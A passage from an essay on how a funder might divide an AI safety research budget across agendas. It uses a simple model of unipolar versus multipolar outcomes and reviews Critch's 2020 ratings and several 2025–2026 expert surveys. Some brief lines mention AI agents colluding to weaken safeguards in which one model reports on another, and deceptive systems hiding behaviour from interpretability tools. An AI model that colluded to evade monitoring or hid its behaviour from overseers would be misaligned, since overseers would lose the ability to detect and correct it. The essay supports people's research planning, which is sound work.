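Suppose other funders were already going to spend as much on A as the foundation's entire budget. The easy gains in A would be gone, and the next euro would achieve more in B or C. At p = 0.5, the best split would then be nothing for A, 55% for B and 45% for C, even though A is still the most valuable of the three. A foundation that looked only at which agenda was most important would choose exactly the wrong one. (This assumes that the companies are doing the same work the foundation would have paid for.)

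The calculation also leaves out deadlines. Suppose C is a project on how rival governments should write a treaty for their AI systems, and there is a 60% chance that they will sign one before the project finishes. C's expected value at p = 0.5 then falls from 4.5 to 1.8, and its best share of the budget falls from 27% to about 6%.

Alternatively, the foundation could save its money until it knows which scenario is coming. If waiting did no harm, it would then choose correctly between B and C and achieve 8.5 on average, compared with 5.5 for choosing A now. (These figures use the simpler model, without diminishing returns.) But research that starts late has less time to have an effect, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay destroys less than about 35% of the research's value. A lead could also turn into dominance quickly, so by the time the foundation knows which scenario is coming, it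 may be too late for useful research.

### Agendas that affect each other

The foundation can't always judge agendas separately. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch's (2020) main hope for interpretability is that it could help institutions cooperate when they rely heavily on AI.

Suppose C produces peace agreements worth 8 in a multipolar world if each side can inspect the other's system, and 2 if it can't. Suppose also that reliable inspection has a 50% chance of arriving if the foundation funds A and a 10% chance if it doesn't. C is then worth 5 if the foundation funds A and 2.6 if it doesn't. Someone who evaluated the agendas one at a time would either miss almost half of C's value or credit C with value that depends on A.

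Research agendas can also work against each other. If research on cooperation makes AI agents better at colluding, as Critch fears, it could weaken safeguards that rely on one model to report another.

### Research that changes which world arrives

Research could change p, which the foundation has so far treated as something it can estimate but not influence. If developers come under pressure to sell aligned systems instead of hoarding them, as Critch expects, success in single-agent alignment would spread powerful AI widely and make a multipolar world more likely.

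Other research could have the opposite effect. Better protection against theft of model weights would stop rivals from copying the leader's model, which might help the leader stay ahead. A project to build a system capable of a pivotal act would aim to raise p directly.

To include these effects, the foundation has to decide which world it prefers. Suppose it values a multipolar future at 60 and a unipolar one at 40, before counting the benefits of the three agendas. Research that lowers p by five percentage points then adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected value, which is equal to the difference between A and C at p = 0.5. If the two values were reversed, the same research would subtract 1.

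Better forecasting can't remove this difficulty. Two foundations could agree about p and about how useful each agenda is in each world, and still disagree about whether a project does good, because one fears a dictator and the other fears a war.

### Critch's ratings from 2020

Real rankings of research rarely separate the scenarios like this. Critch came closest in 2020, when he sorted research areas by the number of humans and AI systems in the simplest situation each area applies to. He rated each area from 0 to 10 on how much new contributions would help prevent extinction or something comparably bad, and on how neglected the area was. He called the scores entirely subjective and deliberately didn't defer to other researchers.

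| Research area | Humans / AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | one / one | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability in machine learning | many / many | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | many / one | 7 | 5 |
| Human–robot interaction | one / one | 6 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | many / one | 6 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | one / one | 4 | 5 |
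| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | none / one | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training agents together) | none / many | 2 | 4 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | one / one | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | none / one | 1 | 3 |

The scores follow the number of humans more closely than the number of AI systems. All three areas with many humans score at least 6, while the two areas with many AI systems score 8 and 2. Critch marked down multi-agent reinforcement learning because he thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He marked down robustness partly because companies will pay for it anyway, since they need it to sell products.

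Critch openly based this on a guess that powerful, alignable AI would be widely distributed, which in the foundation's terms means he had a low p. He said he was betting mostly on that outcome and welcomed research by others on the alternative.

Christiano, who replied to the post, would have ranked the areas differently. Part of the disagreement was about Critch's assumption that companies release a product once it passes a reliability threshold, so that research on reliability only brings the release forward. Christiano suggested that companies might instead weigh reliability against speed. A developer with better methods could then release a somewhat slower and more reliable system than it otherwise would have. He also thought that improving institutions directly was among the most valuable things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

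Raemon, a reader who later reviewed the post, traced the disagreement to the number of systems each side expected. Researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, tend to expect the first developer of very powerful AI to gain an overwhelming advantage. Critch expected many systems to arrive in smaller pieces and become dangerous as they interact. Raemon also pointed out that a low score can mean either that research matters little or that it could be both very useful and easy to misuse. Critch gave agent foundations a 3 for the second reason.

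These 2020 ratings are now mainly of historical interest. Critch predicted that interpretability's neglect would fall from 6 to 2 by 2030 as companies found commercial uses for it. Interpretability has clearly attracted far more work since then, so much that one leading team decided the field had put too much into sparse autoencoders. A funder who used the 2020 scores today would probably give interpretability too much.

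### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Roughly half worked in universities, and most of the rest in industry or for non-profits.

Respondents chose the fields they knew and scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least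 three ratings on each question.

The table groups some of these areas by field. The last column is the plain average of the areas' promise scores.

| Field | Areas ranked | Ranks | Average promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for specific dangers, such as hacking | 3 | 2–5 | 19.8 |
| Multi-agent interactions | 6 | 7–18 | 17.5 |
| Science of evaluation | 5 | 6–25 | 16.5 |
| Choosing values and building them in | 5 | 10–37 | 15.8 |
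| Interpretability | 7 | 13–60 | 13.5 |
| Cooperative AI and mechanism design | 3 | 56–64 | 10.8 |

Evaluation, probably the most general agenda here, did very well. Results for interpretability were mixed. Checking whether its methods work came 13th, but analysing features and circuits came 60th, and respondents disagreed about it more than about almost any other area.

Respondents rated work on groups of agents highly when it involved measuring or securing them. They ranked mechanism design, the design of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome, near the bottom. This may reflect a general preference for practical work, since they also gave low scores to much of the theory of machine learning. But they didn't dismiss all the theory of cooperation, because an area that includes the study of whether agents cooperate when they can read each other's code ranked 16th.

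These ranks are fragile. Only four to seven people rated each multi-agent area, and many of them may work in the area they rated. Managing conflicts between different values ranked 10th based on four people's ratings. If one of them had scored it one point lower on both questions, it would have fallen to about 20th.

The high scores for multi-agent work also don't show that the respondents expect a multipolar world. A thousand agents owned by one company can interact badly too, and the respondents were rating a two-year investment, which favours problems that already exist. Methods for reducing the concentration of power in AI, the area closest to research that changes p, received too few ratings to be ranked.

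### Newer surveys

The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 people attending a summit on existential risk where the field should direct more or fewer resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), preventing people from using AI to seize lasting power scored +0.78, and preventing a takeover by misaligned AI −0.14.

Differences in when respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) explain much of the second result. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents who saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

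When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States were among the top choices. These results fit the view of Michael Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He argues that research reduces risk only when governments and companies adopt its recommendations, and that too few people work on getting them to do so.

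Commenters objected that the guest list favoured one part of the field. One estimated that it represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another said it might be missing the strongest critics of the consensus from a separate group, researchers who work on multi-agent and political risks. Their absence would matter here because they are the most likely to favour agenda C. The question was also ambiguous about whether the budget was fixed or growing. With a fixed budget, giving more to one area means taking money from another, but a respondent who imagined a growing budget could vote for more of everything.

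*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts ranked 24 risks rather than research agendas. According to MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power were both among the five most severe. Competitive dynamics is mainly a danger of having many rivals, while the centralisation of power is mainly a danger of having too few. Even assuming practical, affordable precautions, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These included the centralisation of power but not competitive dynamics.

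Two smaller polls are relevant to the value of particular agendas. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026), 84% of the forum readers who voted agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split on this, though many of them specialise in animal welfare or extreme suffering. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers don't think current agendas cover the plausible approaches well. If they are right, a funder choosing between existing agendas should also look for new ones.

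No question reported from O'Brien's survey, the 2026 leaders' survey, the risk study or CaML's poll covers how many powerful AI systems respondents expect, which makes the average ratings hard to use. Suppose two experts agree that C is worth 1 in a unipolar world and 8 in a multipolar one. The first thinks p is 0.2 and rates C at 6.6. The second thinks p is 0.8 and rates it at 2.4. Their average of 4.5 suggests moderate support for the research, although they disagree only about p. A survey could avoid this by asking respondents to rate each agenda once for each scenario and to estimate p separately. Funders could then use their own estimate of p to work out the budget shares.
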